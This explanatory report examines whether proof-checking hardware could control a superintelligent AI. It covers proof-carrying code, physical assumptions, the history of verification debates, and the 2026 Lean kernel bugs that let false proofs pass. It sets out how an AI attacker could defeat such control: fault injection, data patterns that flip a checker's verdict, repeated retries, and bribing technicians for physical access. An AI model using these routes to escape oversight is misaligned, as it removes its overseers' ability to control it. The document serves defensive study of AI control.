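# Proof-checking hardware against superintelligent attackers: what mathematics guarantees and what rests on physical assumptions

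## What a proof-checking chip does and what it has to assume

A proof-checking chip is a processor that runs a program only after checking a mathematical proof that the program obeys a stated rule. It combines machine-checked proofs with tamper-resistant hardware like the devices banks use to guard their cryptographic keys. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using such hardware to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. How much it could control depends on which parts of the design are mathematics and which are claims about the physical chip.

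### Proofs and checkers

A formal proof is a list of statements in which every line is either given at the start or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Two rules are enough for a small example. The first allows anyone who has "A implies B" and also "A" to write down "B". The second allows anyone who has assumed A and reached C to write down "A implies C". With these rules, six lines prove that implications chain together:

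1. A implies B (given)
2. B implies C (given)
3. A (assumed)
4. B (first rule, lines 1 and 3)
5. C (first rule, lines 2 and 4)
6. A implies C (second rule, lines 3 to 5)

A proof checker is a program or circuit that goes down such a list and accepts it only if every line follows. It compares the shapes of the lines, so what A, B and C stand for doesn't matter. The checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A checker that rejects everything is sound, so a useful checker must also accept the proofs that people need.

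Soundness depends on the axioms the checker starts from. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) gives the simplest way to destroy it, which is to add one bad axiom that counts as a proof of any formula, including "false". Someone trustworthy must therefore choose the axioms. The statement to be proved must also come from someone trustworthy, because an adversary who could choose it would prove something irrelevant or empty. The adversary supplies only the proof. When the statement is about a program, the specification is the formal text of the rule the program must obey.

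### Proof-carrying code

George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, turned this into a way of running software from untrusted sources. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered users who want to install small routines in an operating system's kernel, the privileged core where a stray write to memory can corrupt the whole system. The kernel could interpret the routine and check each step, but this is slow. Necula and Lee instead proposed proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a formal proof that it satisfies a published rule. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

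Their worked example is a program of six instructions and a return. The kernel keeps a table whose entries each have two words, a tag and a data word. A user's routine receives the address of its own entry in a register called r0. It may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel's side of the bargain is a precondition:

> r0 is a valid 64-bit number, r0 and r0 + 8 are readable, and if the tag stored at r0 is not zero, then r0 + 8 is writable.

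The user's program adds one to the data word if the tag permits it. To find out what needs proving, the kernel works backwards through the instructions. Each load from an address adds the condition that the address is readable, each store adds the condition that it is writable, and each branch splits the condition into two cases. After some tidying, the result for this program is a single statement:

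> For every value of r0 and every state of memory, the precondition implies that r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 are readable, and that r0 + 8 is writable if the tag at r0 + 8 − 8 is not zero.

Almost all of this repeats the precondition. The only substantive step is that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Machine addition wraps around at 2^64, so the equation holds only if r0 was already a valid 64-bit number, which explains the first clause of the precondition. Necula and Lee's checker, which is about five pages of C, validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds. In their main experiment, which used network traffic filters of 8 to 47 instructions, validation took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds on a 175-MHz machine.

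The scheme is robust against tampering because the kernel computes the statement from the code it actually received. If someone alters the code in transit, the old proof will almost certainly fail to match the new statement. If the altered code and proof still pass, the altered code is also safe to run.

Necula and Lee proved their theorem about accepted programs for an abstract machine, a mathematical model of the DEC Alpha processor that halts at any forbidden access. The theorem guarantees that a certified program never halts for that reason. They deliberately left the pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts out of the model, arguing that a complete description would be very complex and hard to trust, and that their tasks did not need one. That was reasonable for a packet filter written without hostile intent.

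Appel and colleagues later set out to build the smallest useful checker of this kind, for the Sparc processor, and counted every line that a user would have to trust. The total was 2,668 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for the Java systems of the day. The checking program took up only 803 of those lines. Another 1,465, more than half the total, described the Sparc's instructions. Omitting an instruction from that description is harmless, because the safety rule treats any missing instruction as illegal. But a physical effect missing from the description can still occur, because the rule does not forbid it.

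### The gate chip and its guarantee

A chip built on this principle, here called a gate chip, holds a rule S, a checker, and the axioms of some logic. Someone submits a program P with a proof that P satisfies S. The chip copies both into memory that outsiders cannot change, works out from P the exact statement that needs proving, and checks the proof against it. It runs that same copy of P only if the check passes. Without the protected copy, an attacker who could swap in another program after the check would not need to forge a proof. A gate chip could also control a laboratory machine, permitting an action instead of running a program.

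The proof concerns P running on a design model, the mathematical description of the hardware; call it M. What the chip's owner gets is therefore a conditional:

> If the logic is consistent, the checker is correct, the chip follows M, and nothing outside M disturbs it, then every program that runs satisfies S.

Consistency is enough for the first condition when a rule has the form "this never happens", even though a consistent logic can still prove some false statements. If P could break such a rule, it would do so on some input after a finite number of steps, and any logic capable of ordinary arithmetic could prove that it does by following those steps. A consistent logic therefore couldn't also prove that P never breaks the rule. Rules of the form "this eventually happens" require more than consistency.

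The third and fourth conditions are physical assumptions that the real device behaves as M describes, and the evidence for them comes from engineering and measurement. In *BP*, a paper on what security proofs deliver, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) sort the assumptions behind such proofs by who can do anything about them. An operator can enforce some, for instance by switching off a feature that the proof does not cover. Others concern the attacker's powers, which the operator cannot control. The rest are hypotheses about the world, such as that hardware performs to its specification. If one of these hypotheses fails, the theorem about M is still true, but it no longer implies anything about the chip.

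The conditional unpacks into seven layers, from the meaning of the rule down to the room in which the chip sits.

| Layer | What has to be true there |
|---|---|
| Specification | S rules out everything that its writers wanted to rule out |
| Logic | The axioms and rules never lead to a contradiction |
| Checker | The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules |
| Compiler and runtime | The machine code in memory is the code that the proof is about, and it starts in the state that the proof supposes |
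| Circuit | The gates and registers, as drawn, carry out each instruction as M describes |
| Transistors | The factory built what the drawing shows, and the parts switch and hold their values as the circuit designer supposed |
| Surroundings | Voltage, temperature and radiation stay within limits, and nobody probes or disturbs the chip |

Engineers can replace trust with proof for some of these rows. Necula and Lee's proofs concern machine code directly, so a bug in the user's compiler cannot hurt the kernel. But the checker is also a compiled program, and a bug in its compiler could. Tan, who works with the verified programming language CakeML, describes software that its makers prove correct and compile entirely inside a proof assistant, which removes the unverified compiler and the unverified file-reading code from the list. Further down, each proof needs a model of the parts beneath it.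 CyBOK's *Hardware Security* (2021), a chapter of a reference work on computer security, points out that even a processor's instruction set, which programmers treat as the machine, is a model of it.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind a real verified system. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel, with machine-checked proofs that its code does what its specification describes. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as modelled, stays within its operating conditions and has not been tampered with, and that attached devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. Finally, they assume that higher-order logic is consistent and the proof assistant is correct, but the developers advise anyone worried about the proof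 to worry about the hardware and low-level code first. That is probably the right order for a kernel, but real checkers have had bugs, and a gate chip would face people actively looking for them.

The top row of the table differs from the rest because a wrong S defeats the scheme even on perfect hardware, since the chip will enforce the wrong rule. The developers of seL4 warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof assistant Lean, gives a small example. Two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement.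 A mistake is dangerous when it makes a rule too weak and therefore too easy to prove. For example, if the writers of S wanted to stop information leaving by any route but only forbade writing to the network port, a program that signals through its timing would pass. Writing a good S for a powerful AI is a hard problem, and no improvement in chips will solve it. The rest of this report assumes that S captures what its writers meant.

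### Which jobs need cryptography

Checking a proof needs no cryptography. The checker, the axioms and S can be public, because knowing every detail of them does not help an attacker prove a falsehood. Necula's 1997 follow-up, *Proof-Carrying Code*, contrasts proof checking with the usual practice of accepting code because a trusted person or compiler produced it. A proof is about what the program does, regardless of who wrote it. Cryptography can establish who produced a program, but trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith.

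A working gate chip would also have jobs that do need cryptography. Its owners will eventually want to change S or repair the checker, and the chip must then distinguish their update from an impostor's. No proof can settle that, because who has the authority to change the rule is not a fact about programs. The standard tool for this is a digital signature. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), a since-retired US draft standard for cryptographic devices, says that a signature authenticates the origin of a message, shows that nobody has altered it, and prevents the signer from later denying it. The owners sign each update with a secret key that they keep, and the chip needs only their public key to verify the signature. The public key can be read by anyone, as long as outsiders cannot replace it.

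Proving to a distant party which chip is running requires more of the device. An inspector on another continent sees only messages, and any computer can send a message claiming to be a gate chip. The usual solution is attestation, in which the chip signs its reports with a private key that exists nowhere else. *Hardware security*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, describes the base for this as a hardware root of trust, a small block of unchangeable code and keys. A chip that decrypts confidential programs also has to hold a secret. Both jobs depend on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that some computation, such as recovering a private key from its public partner, would take too long to be feasible. Both also require that the secret never leave the chip.

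### Attacks and attackers

A side channel leaks information by a route other than the intended output. NIST's glossary definition covers running time and memory use as well as physical effects such as power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. Side channels threaten secrets, so an eavesdropper who records a gate chip's current while it checks a proof learns nothing useful if the proof and the checker are public, but the same recording during attestation might reveal the private key.

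A fault is a physical event that makes hardware compute something other than its design prescribes. Some faults are accidents, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. Fault injection means causing them on purpose, and MITRE's *CAPEC-624*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists electromagnetic pulses, laser pulses, clock glitches and extreme temperatures among the means. Faults threaten the proof check itself because the checker's verdict is at some moment a few bits in a circuit, and an attacker who can change "reject" to "accept" at that moment can pass the check without a valid proof.

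A device with tamper response detects physical intrusion and then erases its secrets or disables itself. At the highest of four security levels, NIST's draft required a protective envelope around the whole device that was highly likely to detect penetration from any direction, and it required the device to then immediately erase the unencrypted secrets inside. It also required protection against voltages and temperatures outside the normal range. Erasure suits a device whose value lies in its keys, but a gate chip that only checks proofs has no keys to erase, so its tamper response would have to stop it from running anything.

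How far any of this matters depends on what the attacker can reach, and four access levels cover the cases:

1. *Submit proofs.* The attacker sends programs and proofs and learns whether the chip accepts them. With S set aside, the openings are a flaw in the logic or in the checker, including the part that reads badly formed input.
2. *Run accepted programs.* The attacker's own code executes on the chip. In the model it satisfies S, but every instruction also takes time, draws current and warms the silicon, and S may not mention those effects.
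3. *Stand beside the device.* The attacker brings instruments. Tehranipoor (2021), in *Fault Injection Attacks*, grades such attacks from the non-invasive, which are cheapest and need no physical tampering, to the invasive, which are expensive and need a full picture of the chip's inner workings.
4. *Influence manufacture.* The attacker changes the design files or the production process, and the finished chip never matches M in the first place.

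An AI that runs on a server and has no body starts at the first or second level. It could get further by having people act for it. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves think that advanced AIs will probably be able to manipulate humans by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and a bribed technician can stand beside the device.

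## The case that a proof covers a model and not the machine

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Their critics agree, but deny that anyone can prove such an impossibility for a physical chip. This objection is decades older than their proposal and began with a false alarm about nuclear war.

### The moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had detected its own signals reflecting off the risen moon, which the system's designers hadn't predicted. The officials who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a proof that the system's program was correct would not have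 prevented the mistake.

A correctness proof shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Both the program and the specification are based on a model of the world, and at Thule that model contained missiles and no moon. Because the proof relates one description to another, Smith wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call the result "relative consistency". Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to a model, but Smith argued that nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world. Every model leaves things out, because otherwise nobody could reason with it, but a machine acts in the whole world, including the parts left out.

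Simulation can't close this gap because it runs inside the model. Smith thought that experience could narrow it. People mostly trust a program because it has worked for a long time where they use it, and a proof is "at best added insurance". That trust is reasonable as long as future conditions resemble past ones.

Smith's examples mostly concern the world around the computer, such as cyclists stuck at traffic lights because their bicycles contain too little metal to trigger the sensor. He considers hardware by far the easiest level to get right, although he also mentions a faulty chip in another warning system that put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles. A gate chip has a much narrower job than a missile warning system, so Smith's objection matters for the chip only if the objection also applies to the computer itself.

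### Fetzer and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that people can establish an algorithm's properties by deduction because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a running program, he said, is part of a physical system, whose behavior people can learn only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". His main target was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had called programming an exact science in which pure deduction from a program's text can reveal every consequence of running it.

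*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter to the journal from ten verification researchers, called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. It objected that nobody in their field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare had promised one. Fetzer also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from the relative verification possible for physical systems, which is never conclusive.

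The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviewed several of the calmer replies, which did more to locate the disagreement. Bevier and two co-authors argued that at the level of logic gates the gap is too small to matter. They accepted that a physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the Boolean function, but argued that to deny that the function is a useful model of the gate is to deny that physical science is possible. Dobson and Randell treated a correctness proof as evidence that rules out certain kinds of error. In their view, the claim that a program will run correctly can be falsified but never proved.

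Barwise saw verification as a branch of applied mathematics, with the same limits as other branches. He called the mistake of confusing a model with the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification". But he thought that models of computers are unusually good, because people build computers and understand how they work. He wrote that modelling the computer is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires.

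A correction to Barwise's article shows how close the two sides were. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" could mean the computer's real surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Hoare was wrong on the first reading and right on the second, but then the result is only as useful as the description is accurate. Fetzer insisted in a later online exchange that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

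So Fetzer was right about the logic, and his more careful opponents did not dispute it. Both sides would have accepted a conditional guarantee like the one a gate chip's owner gets. Barwise's argument has some force on the separate question of how well the model fits. The moon was not built to match a radar operator's model, but engineers build transistors to act as switches and throw away the ones that don't.

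### A verified chip that nobody had verified

VIPER was a microprocessor that the British defence ministry's radar laboratory designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. Its designers kept it simple so that others could verify it. They gave it few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and they made it stop when it detected an error in itself. They also described it at four levels of detail:

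1. *Top level:* what each instruction does to the memory and the visible registers.
2. *Major state:* the sequence of events that carries out each instruction.
3. *Block model:* the instruction decoder, the arithmetic unit, the memory and the connections between them.
4. *Gates:* the circuit itself.

*The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989) describes what Avra Cohn proved about the VIPER chip with a proof assistant at Cambridge. She proved that the major state level agrees with the top level. This established less than it might seem to, because both descriptions use the same expression for the arithmetic unit and the proof never has to evaluate it. For the block model, she derived the effect of every instruction in several million steps of inference, but for practical reasons she did not finish comparing the results with the top level. To her knowledge, nobody had formally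 proved anything at or near the gate level, although one of the designers had checked the gates with a new simulation method. A company was nevertheless advertising VIPER as having "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

Cohn objected that the work was unfinished, and also that the proof covered descriptions of the chips rather than the chips themselves. She found minor errors in the top two descriptions that the manufactured chips didn't seem to have. The chips were already under construction when her work on the major state level began, and the manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents. An error could just as easily have been in the chips and missing from the descriptions, and the proof would not have caught it.

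She also had to translate part of the block model from a diagram into logic, and in her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and noticed the swap only later, by chance. The proof assistant could not have caught the error, because the steps followed correctly from the wrong description.

Her results also assume normal operation, meaning that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out counter isn't already at its maximum. The top-level specification covers neither resets nor time-outs, so even a complete proof against it could not show that VIPER resets properly. In a power station this is a gap to fill with testing, but an attacker may be able to reset a gate chip at a chosen moment, and the theorem doesn't cover what the chip does then.

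Cohn hoped that designers, verifiers and manufacturers would one day work from a single formal text, which would prevent mistakes like the swapped lines. But she held that "proof" doesn't meaningfully apply to a physical chip or to its designers' intentions. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) concluded that the two sides in the dispute over the advertising fundamentally disagreed about what "proof" means.

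### The objection to provably safe AI

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises the same objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. He compares it with the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

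Dickson argues that to prove something about the physical outcome, engineers would need a complete set of rules for the relevant part of the world and complete data about its starting state. They have neither. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, they would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 the leading simulation of this kind covered a single minimal cell for twenty simulated minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. As for the data, a 2024 map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

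These numbers count only against rules that mention human bodies, so they don't affect a rule like "this program never writes outside its own memory", which requires no biology. Omohundro, who doesn't expect anyone to prove DNA harmless, made a similar reply under Dickson's post. He wants synthesis machines to refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a responsible authority, so that people decide what is safe and the machine enforces their decision.

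That deals with the biology, but the argument now depends on the lock. Dickson asks how the owner of such a machine would know that it matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no backdoor. He expects the answer to involve continuous and intrusive inspection. Omohundro relies on tamper response, but the same question arises about the hardware that provides it. In their original paper, Tegmark and Omohundro list sensor reliability as an open problem, which they hope to reduce but don't claim to eliminate. A tamper detector is a sensor, so their certainty about what an AI cannot do depends here on a component that they don't claim is fully reliable.

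*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the software-testing researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, describes gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. For example, computers calculate with rounded numbers, so a verifier who treats them as exact real numbers will reach conclusions that don't apply to the program. Hatfield-Dodds also objects to schemes that prove an AI safe relative to a model of the world, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would prefer to spend the effort on studying the threats directly.

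For a gate chip, though, moving the problem is useful. The proofs leave the chip's owner with one set of questions about M, instead of a separate worry about every program that an AI submits. The answers apply to every program that will ever run.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) makes the most general version of the argument, that any attempt to specify safe behaviour through software, data and rules runs into limits of principle. One limit is that any specification of an outside, ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete, which is a problem for whoever writes S. Another is that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, and so intractable in general. But a "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem always has a short certificate that is easy to check, even if it is hard to find. A gate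 chip only has to check the certificate, because whoever submits the program must find it.

Young's remedy is physically enforced limits that hold regardless of what the software does. A fuse that caps a machine's power supply would be a simple example. Such a limit needs no theorem about the program, but it relies on another physical assumption, that the fuse works.

### Does known physics fill the gap?

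Omohundro also objected to Dickson's statement that the sciences lack complete rules. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, accounts for everything in everyday life. The theory holds up to energies of about 10^11 electron volts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. An attacker without a black hole or a particle accelerator therefore has no unknown physics to exploit. Omohundro added that engineers base their models on these laws, and that researchers have started to write such models in the language of proof assistants.

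One commenter doubted that Carroll was right, but had a better argument that knowing the laws of physics isn't enough for engineering. People who work on optical fibres, friction or semiconductors each use their own approximations, which they choose by measurement. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the unusual kinds of ice that form under pressure. Where engineers have no good approximation, they overbuild until the remaining effects don't matter.

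A commenter with experience of molecular simulation defended physics. He argued that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out and why the omission is small, and that a large enough computer could calculate the freezing point of water from the basic laws. But he limited his claim to physics, and said he probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

Omohundro has the stronger argument about the laws, and it answers Dickson's point about missing rules in basic physics. The objection about chips remains, because a proof about a chip starts from the digital model M. Many approximations separate M from the basic laws, and each drops effects that are small in the circumstances it was made for. Omohundro himself gives the good example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in cells nearby. This involves no new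 physics, but the designers' digital model did not include the possibility of one cell disturbing another.

He also argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Chip designers already follow a factory's layout rules, and a circuit that obeys them will normally behave as its digital description predicts. Barwise made the same point, and it is the proponents' best reply. Omohundro compared this to bridge building, where engineers follow established rules and bridges rarely fall down. A critic answered that the rules work for builders who want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still build one that fell. Omohundro conceded that present engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class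 of adversaries.

He believes that such a proof must exist for any system that really is safe, and cites Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms. But the theorem doesn't establish his claim, because axioms about a chip describe many possible chips, and the physical chip is at best one of them. It may be safe for a reason the axioms leave out, in which case no proof exists. It may also violate one of the axioms and be unsafe despite the proof.

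Another exchange concerned the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A commenter pointed out that proving a ship will keep its power is trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Proving it from basic physics is hopeless, and no level in between is obviously the right one. Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent physical failures, but that engineers can bound their probability and limit an adversary's ability to trigger them. This position is sensible, but it offers a bound on the probability of failure instead of a proof that failure is impossible. Dickson had already told another commenter why he found such bounds unsatisfying: a guarantee that a DNA machine will make a weapon only one percent of the time is of little interest when a single failure is so serious and people are trying to cause one.

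### Why an attacker changes the numbers

The weaker of the critics' two claims is that a physical assumption may be false. This is true of every machine, including the aircraft people fly in. Engineers manage the risk by measuring how often parts fail, leaving margins and adding spares. If this were the only objection, a gate chip would be very trustworthy, about as much as other well-made hardware.

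The strong claim is that a capable attacker searches for the assumption that is false, so failure rates from ordinary use no longer measure the risk. Omohundro makes the same argument against software testing. He says tests can bound a program's error rate if real use resembles the tests, but an adversary looks for the strange inputs they missed, so software needs proofs. But the evidence that memory holds its values and that clocks keep time also comes from tests, so his argument applies to the hardware in his own design too. He partly recognises this, since he says that the accuracy a model needs depends on the strength of the adversary and that a powerful AI would look for the model's weaknesses.

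Suppose a gate chip's verdict on a proof depends on five physical assumptions, and engineers have estimated the chance that each one fails during a single check. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Assumption | Failure chance per check, ordinary use | Failure chance per check, attacker picks the data |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage stays in range | 4 × 10^-10 | 4 × 10^-10 |
| Memory holds its values | 3 × 10^-10 | 10^-3 |
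| Clock keeps time | 10^-10 | 10^-10 |
| Temperature stays in range | 10^-10 | 10^-10 |
| No stray particle flips the verdict | 10^-10 | 10^-10 |
| **Sum** | **10^-9** | **about 10^-3** |

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. So in ordinary use, the chance of any failure during one check is at most one in a billion. If the chip does a million checks a year for ten years, the chance of any failure in that time is at most 10^7 × 10^-9, or 1%. The chance of wrongly accepting a bad proof is lower, since many failures would crash the chip or make it reject a good proof.

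The memory figure, however, is an average over the data that people normally submit. Suppose one pattern of data turns up by accident once in 10^8 checks, and when it does, it disturbs the memory so that the verdict flips from "reject" to "accept" one time in a thousand. This adds only 10^-11 to the average. In ten years of ordinary use, the engineers should expect 0.0001 failures from this pattern, so they will almost certainly never see one.

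An attacker who knows the pattern can submit it every time. The sum rises from 10^-9 to about 10^-3, a million times worse, although nothing about the chip has changed. The attacker can also try again, so the bound for n tries is:

> chance of a failure in n tries ≤ n × (p₁(c) + p₂(c) + p₃(c) + p₄(c) + p₅(c))

Here c is the worst condition the attacker can create, and each p is the chance that one assumption fails under that condition. After 100 tries the bound is 10%. After 1,000 tries it reaches 100% and is no longer informative, but the actual chance is 63% if the tries are independent. At the chip's normal rate, 1,000 tries take less than nine hours.

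A second chip also helps less than usual against an attacker. Suppose the owner installs two identical chips and requires both to accept. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same ordinary check is at most 10^-18. But the attacker sends the same bad pattern to both. Even if the pattern flips each verdict independently, both flip one time in a million, which gives the attacker a 63% chance of success within a year. If both flips have a single cause, such as a dip in a shared power supply, the second chip may add almost no protection. Two chips of different designs would do better, because a pattern that disturbs one may not affect the other.

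### What the strong claim needs

None of this shows that an attack on a real gate chip would succeed. There has to be a condition that makes the chip depart from M in a way that helps the attacker, and most malfunctions don't help. The attacker must also be able to cause that condition. An attacker that can only submit proofs controls the data and the timing, which is why only the memory row changes in the table. It can't lower the voltage or aim a laser at the chip without human help.

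The attacker then has to find the condition. In the example, an attacker that knew nothing and submitted ordinary data at random would need about 10^11 checks on average to succeed through the bad pattern, which would take 100,000 years at the chip's normal rate. An attacker that knew the pattern would need only 1,000 checks. Almost all the difficulty is therefore in the search, which an attacker can do away from the target if it has the chip's layout or another copy to experiment on. How far greater intelligence would shorten that search is an empirical question that proofs can't settle.

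The attacker also needs to be able to retry. If the chip locks itself after ten rejections, the attacker in the example has only a 1% chance of success. But the lock can shut out honest users, who sometimes submit faulty proofs, and the counter that triggers it is one more piece of memory that has to hold its value. Retrying does not help against the logic itself, because if no proof of a false statement exists, no number of attempts will find one.

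Defenders could address this with a bound on the failure probability that holds under every condition the attacker can create. Suppose engineers could show that the memory fails at most once in 10^12 checks, whatever data anyone loads, and that the same holds for the other four assumptions. Then no choice of data could raise the total failure probability above 5 × 10^-12 per check, and an attacker with ten million tries would have at most one chance in 20,000, however clever it was. Ordinary failure statistics cannot supply such a bound, because they are averages and nobody can test every possible input. The bound would have to come from a more detailed physical model of how memory cells behave under any pattern of use, and that model would have its own assumptions.

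## Whether the proof checker itself can be trusted

A gate chip can reject every false proof, however many it receives, only if its checker is sound. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models repeatedly got false proofs past the official checker of Lean, the proof assistant used for much of that year's AI mathematics.

A proof checker can accept a false proof if its logic is inconsistent or if the program has a bug. In an inconsistent logic, someone can follow the rules exactly, reach a contradiction and then prove anything. A bug can make the program accept steps that break the rules. The false proofs of 2026 all came from bugs, which programmers can fix, but fixing them doesn't establish that the logic is consistent.

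### Why consistency remains an assumption

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) rules out the most obvious way to settle the matter. It applies to any theory T that is capable of ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If T is consistent, T cannot prove that T is consistent. The argument runs as follows:

1. Proofs are strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them and arithmetic can describe them. Gödel used this to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when T contains no proof of G.
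2. Suppose T proved G. T could then check that proof by calculation, and so prove that a proof of G exists. This contradicts G, so T would be inconsistent.
3. If T is consistent, it therefore contains no proof of G, and G is true. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G".
4. If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

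A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. Mathematicians can prove a theory consistent in a stronger theory, but then they have to assume that the stronger theory is consistent. Mario Carneiro did this for Lean in 2019, showing that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory is consistent with added axioms saying that certain very large sets exist.

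Even a superintelligent attacker can exploit a contradiction in the checker's axioms only if one exists. Bertrand Russell found one in 1902 in the system on which Gottlob Frege had tried to base arithmetic, but no one has found one in modern set theory in about a century of use. The owner of a gate chip can also reduce the risk by choosing weaker axioms. Proofs of a rule like "this program never writes outside its memory" should rarely need the very large sets behind Lean's logic, because the rule concerns the steps of a machine. Weaker axioms would make the chip reject some safe programs whose proofs need stronger ones, but they wouldn't make it accept any unsafe programs.

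### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that checks proofs and that users must trust, accepted the proof. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. But the proof was wrong, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

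In Lean, every expression has a type, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that it has the right type. Users can declare new types by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a tree might be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This declaration is nested because it uses lists of trees to define trees. The kernel handles it by generating an auxiliary type to use in place of "list of trees".

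The bug was in that step. Types like "list" take parameters, such as the type of the entries. A phantom parameter is one that none of the type's data fields use. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, and it never checked what the user had written in their place. An expression that broke the typing rules could go unnoticed there, and an attacker could use it to prove "false", from which any statement follows, including that the Collatz conjecture fails.

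On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a small proof of "false" and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. De Moura said the bug was in Lean's implementation, not its theory.

Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the front end, which translates what users write, checks the argument first. Kumar's proof needed metaprogramming, in which a program builds a declaration and passes it directly to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter memory, so soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component never building a bad expression. He is clearly right about a gate chip, where the attacker supplies the bytes and no front end checks them first.

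Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Lean has expressions called projections that take one field out of a record, such as the second entry of a pair, and each projection names the type of the record. The old version of nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's proof had an expression that exploited this bug in the one place that the official kernel skipped. Each checker would have rejected a proof that exploited only the other's bug.

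A week before the Lean bug was reported, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug and Bailey's checker had a fix. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

### The bug hunt

Earlier that summer, a release on July 22 had fixed another bug that allowed a proof of "false". According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It mattered less than the Collatz bug because it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program has more direct ways to cheat. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in security and found several more programming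 mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught.

Selsam's next reports were more serious. On August 21, a Lean patch closed three more routes to a proof of "false" (Lean, 2026). Three days later, de Moura published a second postmortem, on the whole bug hunt.

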